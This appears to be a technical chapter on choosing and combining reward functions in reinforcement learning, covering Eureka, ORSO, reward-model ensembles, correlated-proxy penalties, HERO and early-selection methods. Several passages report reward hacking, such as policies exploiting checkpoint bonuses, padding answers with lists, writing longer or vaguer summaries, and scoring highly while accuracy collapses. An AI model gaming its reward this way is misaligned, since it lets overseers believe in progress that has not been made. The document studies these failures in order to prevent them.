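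The comparison gave each side an advantage. The PPO settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage because the best reward depends heavily on these settings. But Eureka could pick from hundreds of candidates, whereas the experts had one reward per task. The researchers also used the same task score to choose the winning rewards and to measure their success. They repeated training five times with each winning reward, which guards against a lucky run but would not reveal a flaw in the score.

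Ma and colleagues also measured how closely Eureka's rewards correlated with the human ones on the nine-task benchmark. Most correlated only weakly but still produced better policies. The correlation was lower on harder tasks, and a few rewards correlated negatively with the human ones while performing much better. Ma and colleagues suggest that human rewards are further from optimal on hard tasks, which leaves more room for different and better ones.

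A designer who rejected candidates for looking unlike an expert's reward would therefore have discarded many of the best ones. Rewards that look different can still have the same best policy. Potential-based shaping, for example, can change the reward at every step without changing which policy is best. But an unfamiliar reward is harder to check by reading, so the designer has to rely more on the task score.

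### ORSO: sharing out the training time

Eureka gives every working candidate a full training run, including those that are clearly failing halfway through. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, treat the outer loop as a problem of dividing a fixed amount of training among the candidates. If the designer commits too early, a reward that starts well and then stalls can take the whole budget. If the designer keeps sampling every candidate, none may get enough training. Their algorithm, short for Online Reward Selection and Policy Optimization, proceeds as follows:

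1. GPT-4 writes $K$ candidate rewards, and the program creates a separate untrained policy for each.
2. A selection rule picks one candidate.
3. PPO trains that candidate's policy for a short round, starting from where its last round ended.
4. The program measures the policy on the task reward.
5. It updates its record of that candidate's scores and returns to step 2.
6. When the budget runs out, it returns the policy with the best task score and the reward that trained it.

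In the experiments, a round was one hundredth of a full training run, so a budget of five full runs was 500 rounds. An equal split among 16 candidates gives each about 31 rounds, less than a third of a full run.

ORSO can also replace the pool. GPT-4 writes a new set of candidates once one has received a full run's worth of training, or once all of them have fallen too far behind an earlier winner. It writes half of the new set by revising the best reward so far and the other half from scratch, so that a poor first pool does not determine all later candidates.

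### Five rules for choosing what to train next

This resembles a classic problem in statistics, the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler decides which of several slot machines to play. The difference is that a policy improves as it trains, so a candidate's past scores may understate its future ones. Zhang and colleagues compared five selection rules, most of them from the bandit literature:

| Rule | Which candidate it trains next |
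|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | Each candidate in turn, for five rounds each, then only the one with the highest average task score |
| ε-greedy | The one with the highest average in 90% of rounds, a random one in the rest |
| UCB (upper confidence bound) | The one with the highest average plus a bonus, which is larger for candidates with few rounds |
| Exp3 | A random one, with higher probabilities for candidates that have scored well |
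| D³RB | The one with the lowest estimated total shortfall so far |

Suppose reward A has averaged 0.6 over eight rounds and reward B has averaged 0.5 over two. With ε = 0.1, the ε-greedy rule picks A 95% of the time, because half of its random choices also land on A. UCB adds $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$ to each average, where $t$ is the total number of rounds and $n$ is the number that used that reward. With $t = 10$, A gets 0.60 + 0.76 = 1.36 and B gets 0.50 + 1.52 = 2.02, so UCB picks B, which has been tried less, for the next round of training.

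Dann, Gentile and Pacchiano published Doubling Data-Driven Regret Balancing (D³RB) in 2024. The method assumes that a candidate's total regret (its shortfall in task score against the best possible policy) after $n$ rounds is about $\hat d\sqrt{n}$, where $\hat d$ is a guess that starts the same for every candidate. It always trains the candidate with the lowest $\hat d\sqrt{n}$.

After each round, D³RB tests the guess for the candidate it has just trained. It takes the candidate's average score and adds $\hat d/\sqrt{n}$, the average regret that the guess allows for. If the sum is still below the average of the best candidate, the guess was too optimistic and D³RB doubles it. (The actual test also includes margins for noise.)

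For example, suppose $\hat d$ starts at 1 and B averages 0.2 after four rounds while the leader averages 0.8. B's sum is 0.2 + 1/2 = 0.7, which is below 0.8, so its $\hat d$ rises to 2 and its estimated total regret rises from 2 to 4. D³RB then stops training B until the other candidates' estimates have caught up, which takes 16 rounds for a candidate whose $\hat d$ is still 1. Each doubling cuts a candidate's training to about a quarter of what it would otherwise get, but D³RB never permanently excludes a candidate.

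### What the regret bound guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that when ORSO uses D³RB, the total regret from training any one candidate stays, with high probability, below a limit set by the best candidate's regret, apart from a constant factor and a noise term. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds the best candidate has received. A candidate that always scores a fixed amount below the best possible score adds the same regret every round, so it can stay under the limit only if its share of the training keeps shrinking. Adding more candidates raises the noise term very slowly.

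The proof assumes that one candidate reward always has a total task score at least as high as every other candidate's after the same number of rounds, and that its average score keeps rising. This best reward may start slowly, but the proof doesn't cover cases where another candidate starts faster.

This is a strong assumption, and Zhang and colleagues' motivating example violates it. In that example, one reward leads early and then levels off while another overtakes it. If early rankings can be wrong in this way, the theorem does not apply, and the evidence for D³RB has to come from experiments.

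### How well ORSO performed

The experiments used six tasks in the simulator Isaac Gym. Two were simple balancing problems. In another two, a four-legged robot (Ant) and a humanoid had to cover as much ground as possible. The last two required robot hands to turn an object to a target position, and gave a task reward only when the object was very close to it. For each task, the researchers combined pools of 4, 8 and 16 candidate rewards with budgets of 5, 10 and 15 full training runs. They repeated each combination three times, making 27 trials per task.

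The baseline was naive selection, which trains every candidate fully, as Eureka does. At the largest budget, ORSO's average task score was 56% higher than naive selection's. With budgets of 10 or more, its rewards also did better on average than those written by human experts. Naive selection has the advantage that several graphics processors (GPUs) can train different candidates at once, but by estimates based on the time per training iteration, it needed up to eight GPUs to reach the experts' level as fast as ORSO did on one. D³RB was the best selection rule on average, with Exp3 close behind. Even ε-greedy and explore-then-commit clearly beat naive selection.

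The 56% gain comes from the whole ORSO system, and some of it may not be due to how ORSO allocates training. ORSO tests each reward's code before training and discards any that crashes or returns invalid numbers, while the naive baseline sometimes started with many invalid rewards. ORSO also writes half of each new pool from scratch, whereas Eureka only revises its best reward.

A second experiment better isolates the effect of the selection rule. Zhang and colleagues gave every rule the same fixed pool of 48 or 96 rewards for Ant, a budget of 15 full training runs, and no new candidates. D³RB consistently found an effective reward. Explore-then-commit, ε-greedy and UCB depended more on luck and did not beat the human reward on average. Exp3 and an equal split explored for too long. With 96 candidates, explore-then-commit uses 480 of its 1,500 rounds to explore, but that gives each reward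 only 5% of a full run.

To see whether D³RB had chosen well, the researchers then trained policies on all 96 rewards, five times each. D³RB's choices included the rewards ranked first, fifth and eighth, which averaged 10.24, 9.77 and 9.55 on the task. The best few rewards' scores had overlapping margins of error, so these were probably all good choices. A random choice would have been risky, since half of the rewards scored below about 5.2 and 15 scored below 1. But this is one task with a task reward that is easy to measure, so it's weak evidence about how the selection rules would rank on other tasks.

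A winning reward can also contain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues print the code of the best reward that ORSO selected for Ant, and one of its terms has the wrong sign. According to GPT-4's comment, the term encourages the robot to run straight, but it subtracts a full point when the robot's angle is exactly on target and almost nothing when the robot has turned well away. The reward won anyway, presumably because its much larger terms for speed and balance outweighed this one. Selection can therefore leave such errors unnoticed, and a designer who reused the reward on another robot could not assume that each term worked as its comment described.

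### Screening by progress and success

Testing the reward code before training, as ORSO does, takes little compute because it needs only a random policy. It catches broken rewards but not misleading ones. Another screen, which takes slightly more compute, is to run some partly trained policies and count how often they score high on progress, as measured by the reward, but fail the task.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, used this measure to study rewards for web agents, which carry out tasks such as placing an order on a website. Let $\Psi$ be the progress that a reward reports at the end of an attempt, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $C$ be 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. The high-progress failure rate is

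$$\Pr(C = 0 \mid \Psi > 0.8).$$

If 200 attempts score above 0.8 and 50 of them fail, the rate is 25%.

The researchers compared three ways to measure progress. The first credited visible activity, such as clicks and form edits, and often gave failed attempts high scores. The second had a language model judge the pages the agent saw. It did better but overrated attempts in which the page looked right but the website's database was wrong. The third was the most reliable and checked the database itself, for example to see whether the right product was in the cart. Its advantage is partly built in, because the researchers derived its checks from the same conditions that define success.

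The measure would expose the corridor's entry bonus. The highest possible bonus is 10, so progress above 0.8 means at least nine entries, and an agent that has entered the checkpoint nine times has no time left to reach the goal. The high-progress failure rate is therefore 100%. But an agent that moves at random rarely enters the checkpoint nine times, so the designer would need many attempts, or an agent that had already begun to learn the loop. A low rate may only mean that the policies haven't yet found the exploit. Screening can reject bad rewards early, but the designer still has to train agents on the rest and run a final check.

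### Who supplies the task score?

All of these methods need a measure of success. Zhang and colleagues name this as a key limitation of ORSO, which requires a task reward in advance. Such a reward is easy to write for covering distance but hard to write for walking with a "nice" gait. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) say in *REvolve* that a designer who could write a good fitness function could arguably write a good reward just as easily.

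This objection is too strong as a general claim, because the task score can be sparse, and Dierkes and colleagues observe that sparse objectives are often easy to define. The objection is more convincing when success depends on the quality of the whole behaviour, as in driving.

Ma and colleagues encountered this problem with a simulated humanoid. Eureka's best reward produced a fast runner. When a person replaced the automatic feedback to GPT-4 with written comments on the running style, the new runner was slower and more stable. Of 20 people who had not seen the robot before, a large majority preferred the slower runner.

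REvolve replaces the fitness function with human judgement throughout. GPT-4 writes 16 rewards per generation for seven generations, and each reward trains a policy. People watch pairs of 30- to 40-second videos and choose the one they prefer in each pair. The Elo system, used in chess, turns these choices into ratings. People also tick boxes to show what was good or needs work, and GPT-4 uses this feedback when it revises one reward or combines parts of two. REvolve keeps 13 separate groups of rewards and adds a new reward to its group if its rating is at least the group's average. This preserves more variety than building only on the best candidate, as Eureka does.

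Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on simulated driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand. For the final comparison they recruited new evaluators, whose tastes had not shaped the rewards during the search. These evaluators rated REvolve's policies above those of every other automated method on all three tasks, and above those trained on expert-written rewards. Only a human driver did better. Some margins were small. For the humanoid, REvolve's rating was 1586 against 1557 for a version of Eureka that also used human feedback, which on the standard Elo scale means people would prefer REvolve in about 54% of comparisons. The researchers ran each search only twice because of the cost, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

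Another version of REvolve replaced the human ratings with a hand-written fitness function. The version with human ratings scored higher even on that function. This may be due more to people's comments than to their ratings, since the automatic version gave GPT-4 much less detail about what to improve.

The driving results show how a hand-written score can mislead. Hazra and colleagues retrained policies with their best reward in a new environment with heavier traffic, where an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. The human driver completed all 1,000 steps and scored 0.75, while the REvolve policy lasted an average of 135 steps and scored 0.68. An outer loop that used this score would rate the two drivers nearly equal, despite the large gap in how long they lasted. The result also shows that a reward selected in one environment may not train a good policy in another.

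Human ratings avoid some of these errors but take a lot of work. Each generation of REvolve used ten evaluators, who judged 20 pairs of videos each, so seven generations required 1,400 judgements. People can also judge only what the video shows, and a policy that looks safe for 30 seconds may be unsafe over an hour.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, a system that uses neither human evaluators nor a predefined score. A language model writes candidate rewards from a written description of the robot and its task, and an ordinary training algorithm uses each one to train a policy. The system then records the policies' states and actions. Language models use these records and the same description to devise performance metrics and a rule for ranking the candidates, and the system selects the top-ranked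 candidate.

Cardenoso and Caarls report that LEARN-Opt finds rewards at least as good as Eureka's, even with cheaper language models. They also found that the average candidate fails, so a user has to run the system several times to find a good one. Ranking quality therefore matters more, because a metric that does not separate good candidates from bad ones will usually select one that fails.

The metric measures what the trained policy did, so it can expose a policy that earns a high reward without meeting the metric's standard of success. But generating the metric this way makes it less independent, because language models write both the reward and the metric from the same description and can make the same mistake in both. For example, the Ant reward that ORSO selected includes the code comment "Assuming index 5 is yaw angle", so GPT-4 guessed which number in the robot's state gives its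 heading. If that guess were wrong and a model repeated it when writing the metric, policies that pointed the wrong way would score well on the metric. ORSO avoided this risk because its task reward came from the researchers and measured the distance the robot covered.

A designer who uses a generated metric can recover some independence by reviewing it before the search begins. This is much less work than reviewing every reward, because there is only one metric. The designer can also watch a few policies and check that the metric ranks them sensibly.

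## Can several rewards be combined instead of choosing one?

Choosing one reward discards anything useful that the others measured. Suppose the designer of the three-room cleaning robot has one candidate reward for each room. Any single reward ignores two of the rooms, but the sum of all three covers the whole task.

Several rewards can be combined into a group, called an ensemble, and used together to train one final policy. Unlike selection, which compares finished policies, this needs no separate check. It relies on the rewards being wrong in different cases, so that when one is wrong, the others can outweigh or override it.

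### Voting among shaped policies

A designer who uses potential-based shaping must choose a potential and a scale that multiplies it. The shaping has little effect if the scale is too small, but it overwhelms the task reward and slows learning if the scale is too large. Testing the options takes extra experience in the environment. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015), in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, avoided these tests by learning from all the options at once.

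The agent acts at random and produces a single stream of experience. Several learners use this stream, each adding its own shaping reward to the task reward and estimating the return of every action. This is off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from the behaviour of another. After training, the learners vote on what to do in each state. With three actions, for example, each learner gives 2 points to the action it values most, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Averaging their estimates would give too much influence to learners whose estimates are on a larger scale.

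Potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so the learners all agree once their estimates are accurate, and the winning action is optimal for the task reward. Until then, their estimates differ, and voting can help.

One test was the mountain car problem, in which a car's engine is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so the car must first back away to gain speed. The potentials rewarded position, height and speed. The position potential was deliberately misleading because it encouraged the car to head straight for the goal. Over 1,000 runs, an ensemble of the position and height learners did better than either alone. Adding the speed learner, the best of the three, made the ensemble perform as well as that learner alone. Harutyunyan and colleagues then gave each potential five untuned scales from 1 to 10,000 and added an unshaped learner. This ensemble of 16 learners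 did as well as the one with tuned scales.

The method was meant to speed up learning, and it does not protect against reward hacking. All the learners have the same optimal policies, so any flaw in the task reward affects them all. An ensemble can resist hacking only if some of its members would not reward the exploit.

### Mean, minimum and disagreement penalty

Most research on ensembles as a defence against reward hacking uses reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. A language model then trains on the reward model's scores. Training too long on these scores often leads to reward hacking, which researchers in this area call over-optimization.

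Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ that $k$ reward models give a response:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{penalty}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

The last formula subtracts the variance of the scores, so a response loses points when the reward models disagree about it. The designer sets the weight $\lambda$. Suppose three reward models score four responses as follows, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

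| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Exploit that the third model marks down | 10, 9, 2 | 7 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Exploit that all three overrate | 10, 9, 8 | 9 | 8 | 8.7 |
| Excellent work that the third model underrates | 9, 9, 5 | 7.7 | 5 | 5.9 |

The mean ranks the first exploit above honest work, 7 to 6, because two large errors outweigh one accurate score. The minimum ranks it below honest work, 2 to 6, and the penalty also rejects it. But if the third model shares the flaw and gives the exploit 8, all three rules rank the exploit above honest work. A much larger penalty, with $\lambda$ above 4.5, could still reject it, but would also take at least 3 points from an ordinary response with scores of 7, 6 and 5. The minimum and the penalty are more cautious than the mean, but in the last row they both rank excellent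 work below merely honest work because one model underrated it.

Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale, which reward models don't automatically have. They learn only from differences between two responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to all of a model's scores for that prompt changes none of its predictions. If the third model's scores were 10 points higher, it would give the first exploit 12 and honest work 16. The minimum would then be 9 for the exploit and 6 for honest work, so the one accurate model would have no influence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a training term that pulls each pair's scores towards a sum of zero.

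### How well reward-model ensembles worked

Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges to label the training data and later score the results. They trained five smaller reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels, since human judges often disagree.

The first test used best-of-n sampling, which draws many responses to a prompt (here up to 12,500) and keeps the one with the highest score. Ensembles improved the final result over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Over-optimization did not appear with the minimum or the penalty, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy.

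The ensembles worked less well in reinforcement learning, where taking the minimum reward or penalizing disagreement reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it. Coste and colleagues eliminated it by adding a small penalty for moving away from the initial policy. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which substantially reduced performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each copy. For each task and size, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their top choices differed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining made more similar choices, so an ensemble that varies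 only the last stage of training, like the one Coste and colleagues used, is less diverse than it could be.

The extra diversity from separate pretraining helped. In one test, reward models picked the best of many summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with the initial policy's. It scored the selected summaries higher in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model chose them, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90% when an ensemble with separate pretraining did. But the larger model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a judge that was not trained on this data, they found more hacking after reinforcement learning.

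Some hacks got past even the most diverse ensembles because every member rewarded them. An assistant trained to be helpful began to write about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries got shorter and left out numbers, presumably because vague summaries contain fewer claims that can be wrong.

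Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree mostly on borderline cases similar to their training data. Reinforcement learning can move the policy far from that data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A penalty based on their disagreement would then be too small to correct a large error.

Using models from several developers does not reliably fix this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average verdict of that model and three models from other developers. The trained model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell with longer training while the average verdict kept improving.

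Adding rewards to an ensemble works well only against errors they don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of $n$ unbiased rewards approaches the best achievable true reward at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of rewards roughly halves the shortfall. Reward models built from the same base model are likely to share errors, which don't average out.

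It is also hard to predict how often the whole ensemble will fail from how often pairs of its members fail together, as work cited in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows. Suppose each of three reward models overrates half of a set of exploits, and each pair overrates a quarter of the set in common. If all three overrate the same quarter, the minimum of their scores fails on that quarter. But it is also possible that no exploit is overrated by all three, and then the minimum fails on none of them.

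### Training against every correlated reward

The minimum of three reward models protects only against errors that at least one of them avoids. A broader approach takes the minimum over every reward that could plausibly be the true one. This requires a definition of "plausible", which the correlation test from *Correlated Proxies* provides.

Let $\tilde z$ and $z$ be the proxy and the true reward, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. The proxy is $r$-correlated if

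$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\tilde z\, z] = r > 0.$$

In the traffic example, speed is a correlated proxy because high average speed and short commutes occur together under typical human driving. But human drivers hardly ever stop on the ramp forever, so the correlation provides almost no information about a car that does.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a policy for spending time in situations that are rare under the reference policy. They measure this with the chi-squared divergence,

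$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right],$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ is the (discounted) share of time a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The divergence is 0 if the two policies behave identically. If a policy spends half its time in a situation that takes up 1% of the reference policy's time, the divergence is at least 24. Comparing only the actions in each state would miss some dangerous changes. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks similar to the reference policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

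In the traffic simulator, the reference policy had a true reward of −2,280. Training on the proxy alone lowered it to −57,380, while training with the chi-squared penalty raised it to −1,150. Even training on the true reward reached only −930. The penalty result is for the penalty strength, out of several tried, that gave the highest true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the correlation to define a whole set of possible true rewards. Their method trains the policy to do as well as possible under whichever reward in this set is worst for it. There are infinitely many such rewards, but the worst case has a formula. If $P$ is the policy's average proxy reward on the normalised scale, where the reference policy scores 0, its improvement in true reward over the reference policy is at least

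$$r P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}.$$

Suppose $r = 0.6$. A cautious policy with $P = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1.25$ is guaranteed an improvement of 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. For a policy that optimises the proxy harder, with $P = 3$ and $\chi^2 = 25$, the same calculation gives 1.8 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.4, so it could be much worse than the reference policy. Training against the worst case therefore favours the cautious policy, even though training on the proxy alone would favour the other one.

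The method greatly improved worst-case scores, as one would expect, since that is what it optimises. In the traffic simulator the worst case was −268, compared with about −19,600 for the method from *Correlated Proxies*. But on the actual true reward, the older method did better, by 16.9 to 12.7. It also did better in an RLHF test that included an ensemble:

| Method | Proxy reward | True reward |
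|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −0.29 | 15.97 |
| Reward-model ensemble | −0.17 | 16.12 |
| Worst-case training | −0.21 | 16.32 |
| Chi-squared penalty | −0.23 | 16.51 |

The ensemble earned the highest proxy reward of the three trained policies but the smallest gain in true reward. Worst-case training protects against a bad proxy, but it gives up some performance if the proxy turns out to be fairly good.

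The guarantee also depends on a correlation, $r$, that the designer can't measure without knowing the true reward, and a wrong guess can greatly reduce the true reward the policy earns. In a small simulation of a robot watering tomatoes, Liu and colleagues report a true reward of 8.24 with $r$ set to 0.4, against 5.96 for the reference policy. With $r$ set to 0.1 or 0.7, the true reward was below 0.2. They recommend starting with a moderate value, which seems sensible but gives the designer little guidance.

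### Using a checker to limit a reward model

If a task has an automatic checker, the designer can combine it with a reward model that makes different kinds of errors. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 750 responses to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to verify. The best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected almost a third of the correct ones. A reward model with a low pass mark accepted 92% of the correct answers, but also 46% of the wrong ones.

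Their method, HERO, lets the checker sort the answers and the reward model rank them within each group:

1. The language model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. The checker accepts or rejects each one.
3. The reward model scores all of them.
4. HERO rescales the scores to lie between 0.95 and 1.05 for accepted answers and between −0.05 and 0.05 for rejected ones. (It uses slightly wider ranges when the training problems are hard to verify.)
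5. It gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

Suppose the reward model scores two accepted answers 7 and 3, and three rejected answers 9, 5 and 1. Before the weighting, the accepted answers get rewards of 1.05 and 0.95, and the rejected answers get 0.05, 0 and −0.05. The rejected answer that scored 9 has the highest score of the five, but it still gets a lower reward than either accepted answer.

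The checker prevents the policy from earning a high reward for answers that the reward model scores highly but the checker rejects. When one run trained on hard-to-verify problems with only the reward model, the reward rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps, while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero. When the checker gives every answer the same score, GRPO would learn nothing from the checker alone, but the reward model can still distinguish between the answers.

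Tao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on problems that are easy to verify and got these average scores:

| Training reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Checker alone | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

The results on the hard-to-verify tests are more independent evidence, because a separate language model judged those answers against reference solutions, while a rule-based checker scored the easy-to-verify tests. How the two rewards were combined also mattered. A plain weighted sum of the checker and the reward model scored at most 58.7 on the easy-to-verify tests. HERO's advantage was much smaller when the training problems were hard to verify. In that case, it scored 56.5 on the hard-to-verify tests, compared with 54.2 for the checker alone.

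HERO cannot correct the checker's mistakes. A wrong answer that the checker accepts earns at least 0.95, and it earns more than a correct answer if the reward model scores it higher. A correct answer that the checker rejects earns at most 0.05.

The checker also offers no protection when it rejects every answer to a problem, because the reward model's scores alone then determine which ones training reinforces. Keeping those rewards in a narrow range may not help much, since standard GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. Two rejected answers with rewards of 0.05 and −0.05 would get scores of +1 and −1, the same as a correct and an incorrect answer. Yet grading the rejected answers contributed more to HERO's gains than grading the accepted ones, so Tao and colleagues could not have removed it without losing some of those gains.

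### When to combine and when to select

Combining rewards makes most sense when each one captures a different part of the task, as with the three rooms, or when the designer has no trustworthy separate check. It also helps when training takes a lot of compute, because the designer can train one policy on an ensemble instead of one per reward.

Selecting one reward is better than combining several when most of the candidates are bad and a reliable check is available. Language models that write reward code often produce many poor candidates, as in ORSO's test with 96 rewards. An average over such a pool would mostly reflect the bad rewards, whereas selection needs only one good candidate and a check that can identify it. Selection can also show that none of the candidates is good. If three reward models score an exploit 10, 9 and 8, training on their ensemble teaches the policy to use the exploit,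 and the measured reward is high. A separate check would show that the policies trained on each reward model had all failed.

The designer can also combine rewards and still choose among them, by putting different combinations into the candidate pool. One policy might train on the mean of several rewards, another on their minimum, and others on worst-case objectives with different values of $r$. The designer then uses the held-out verifier to pick the policy that does the task best, and so doesn't have to guess $r$ or the size of a penalty.

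Some published results for combined rewards already depend on this kind of selection. Coste and colleagues chose the penalty weight that gave each method the best final performance in their main reinforcement learning comparison, as scored by the large reward model that stood in for human judges. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise reported results for the penalty strength that did best under the true reward. A designer without such a measure should expect somewhat worse results. A checker that HERO uses in training can't be used to make the final choice, because the policy has already learned to pass it, so that choice needs another check with different errors.

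## How early in training can a reward be judged?

Even a perfect check can pick the wrong reward function if the designer uses it too soon. Suppose two candidate reward functions for the corridor both reward the agent for advancing through the first ten cells. Beyond that, one still rewards each step towards the goal and the other penalizes it. An agent that moves at random gets past the tenth cell in only about one episode in 85, so at first the two functions train nearly the same policy. The goal check scores both policies close to zero, and any difference between the scores is mostly luck.

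### Why a weak policy cannot rank rewards

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved a version of this for a simplified language model that answers a single prompt. Let $Z$ be the set of responses on which two rewards disagree, $\Delta$ the largest disagreement, and $\pi_0(Z)$ the probability that the starting policy gives one of these responses. If

$$\pi_0(Z) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}},$$

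where $B$ depends on how the model represents responses, then the two trained policies stay within $\varepsilon$ of each other until training time $T$. This means that their chances of passing any check differ by at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, if one policy passes 30% of the time, the other passes between 29% and 31%. The condition becomes exponentially stricter as $T$ grows, so the guarantee covers only a limited period.

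Early results can also favour the wrong reward. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyse, training pushes each response up in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a policy gives a half-right answer, worth 0.5, 10% of the time and a fully right answer, worth 1, 0.1% of the time. All other answers are worth 0, so the average reward is 0.051. The half-right answer gets a push of 0.1 × 0.449 = 0.045, about 47 times that of the right one. The policy improves quickly and then stalls, and Shang and colleagues prove that the stall can last arbitrarily long.

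Without partial credit, though, a weak policy may learn nothing. *T1* (2026) describes training a language model on long command-line tasks, many of which it could not complete. A pass/fail reward gave every failed attempt zero, so the researchers instead gave a reward of 1/20 for each check the attempt passed.

The best reward depends on what the policy can already do. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several language models on each of four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between language models. They explain that a policy learns slowly from a reward model that gives similar scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. In another experiment, training on a proxy that separated the responses more clearly worked better for the first couple of epochs than training on the true reward. With longer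 training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

### What an early commitment keeps

The success rates in this table are invented. They show two rewards whose policies a designer tests five times during training:

| Share of training completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with reward A | 35% | 48% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success with reward B | 2% | 10% | 45% | 70% | 80% |

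A designer who chooses a reward at any of the first three tests picks A and ends with a policy that succeeds half the time. Waiting until the last test may not be enough if the selection rule uses average scores, because A averages 46.6% over all five tests and B averages 41.4%, so the rule would still select A.

Researchers have seen this happen with hyperparameters. Population-based training runs many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) reports that the method lowers the learning rate from the start because this improves performance immediately, although good hand-tuned schedules keep it high for much longer. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) found that selecting too often can make the method perform worse than random search. The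 paper's version runs several groups of agents, and the slowest group selects 50 times less often than the fastest. If an agent from a slower group outperforms one in a faster group, a copy of it replaces the weaker agent.

Another option is to compare where the learning curves are heading. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that some training recipes that look better with little compute are worse with more. They fitted each recipe's success rate $R$ after an amount of compute $C$ to the curve

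$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_\infty - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^b},$$

where $R_0$ is the starting level, $R_\infty$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute needed for half the gain, and $b$ the steepness. Suppose two recipes start at 0 with $b = 1$. One has a ceiling of 0.5 and a midpoint of 1, the other a ceiling of 0.8 and a midpoint of 4. At $C = 1$ the first leads by 0.25 to 0.16, but at $C = 16$ it trails by 0.47 to 0.64.

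A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half. But the researchers usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the fits less stable. Even this method needs a run well under way, and they tested it on training recipes, not reward functions.

Early scores are sometimes informative. *EvoNav* (2026) designs rewards for robot navigation. Before any full training, it ranks candidates with tests that need little compute, and these rankings correlated positively with the later ones. Such tests may be good enough to discard poor candidates, even if they can't identify the best.

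### How RHyVE compares rewards from one checkpoint

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, proposed a test of whether a policy is skilled enough to rank a set of rewards. Their method, RHyVE, works as follows:

1. Save a checkpoint of the training run. It includes the policy, the critic (a second network that estimates future reward) and the state of the training algorithm.
2. Make one copy, or fork, for each candidate reward, and train it briefly on that reward.
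3. Score all the copies on the same task measure.
4. Repeat the comparison from the same checkpoint, then do the same at later checkpoints.

The copies share the same training up to the fork, so a lucky start can't explain why one beats another, but chance differences in training after it still can, which is why the repeats matter.

The winner margin is the best copy's score minus the runner-up's. If three copies score 0.30, 0.22 and 0.10, the margin is 0.08. Agreement is the share of repeats won by the most frequent winner, so if one reward wins three out of four repeats, agreement is 0.75. Wu and colleagues trust a ranking if agreement is at least 0.75 and the lower confidence bound on the margin is above 0.01.

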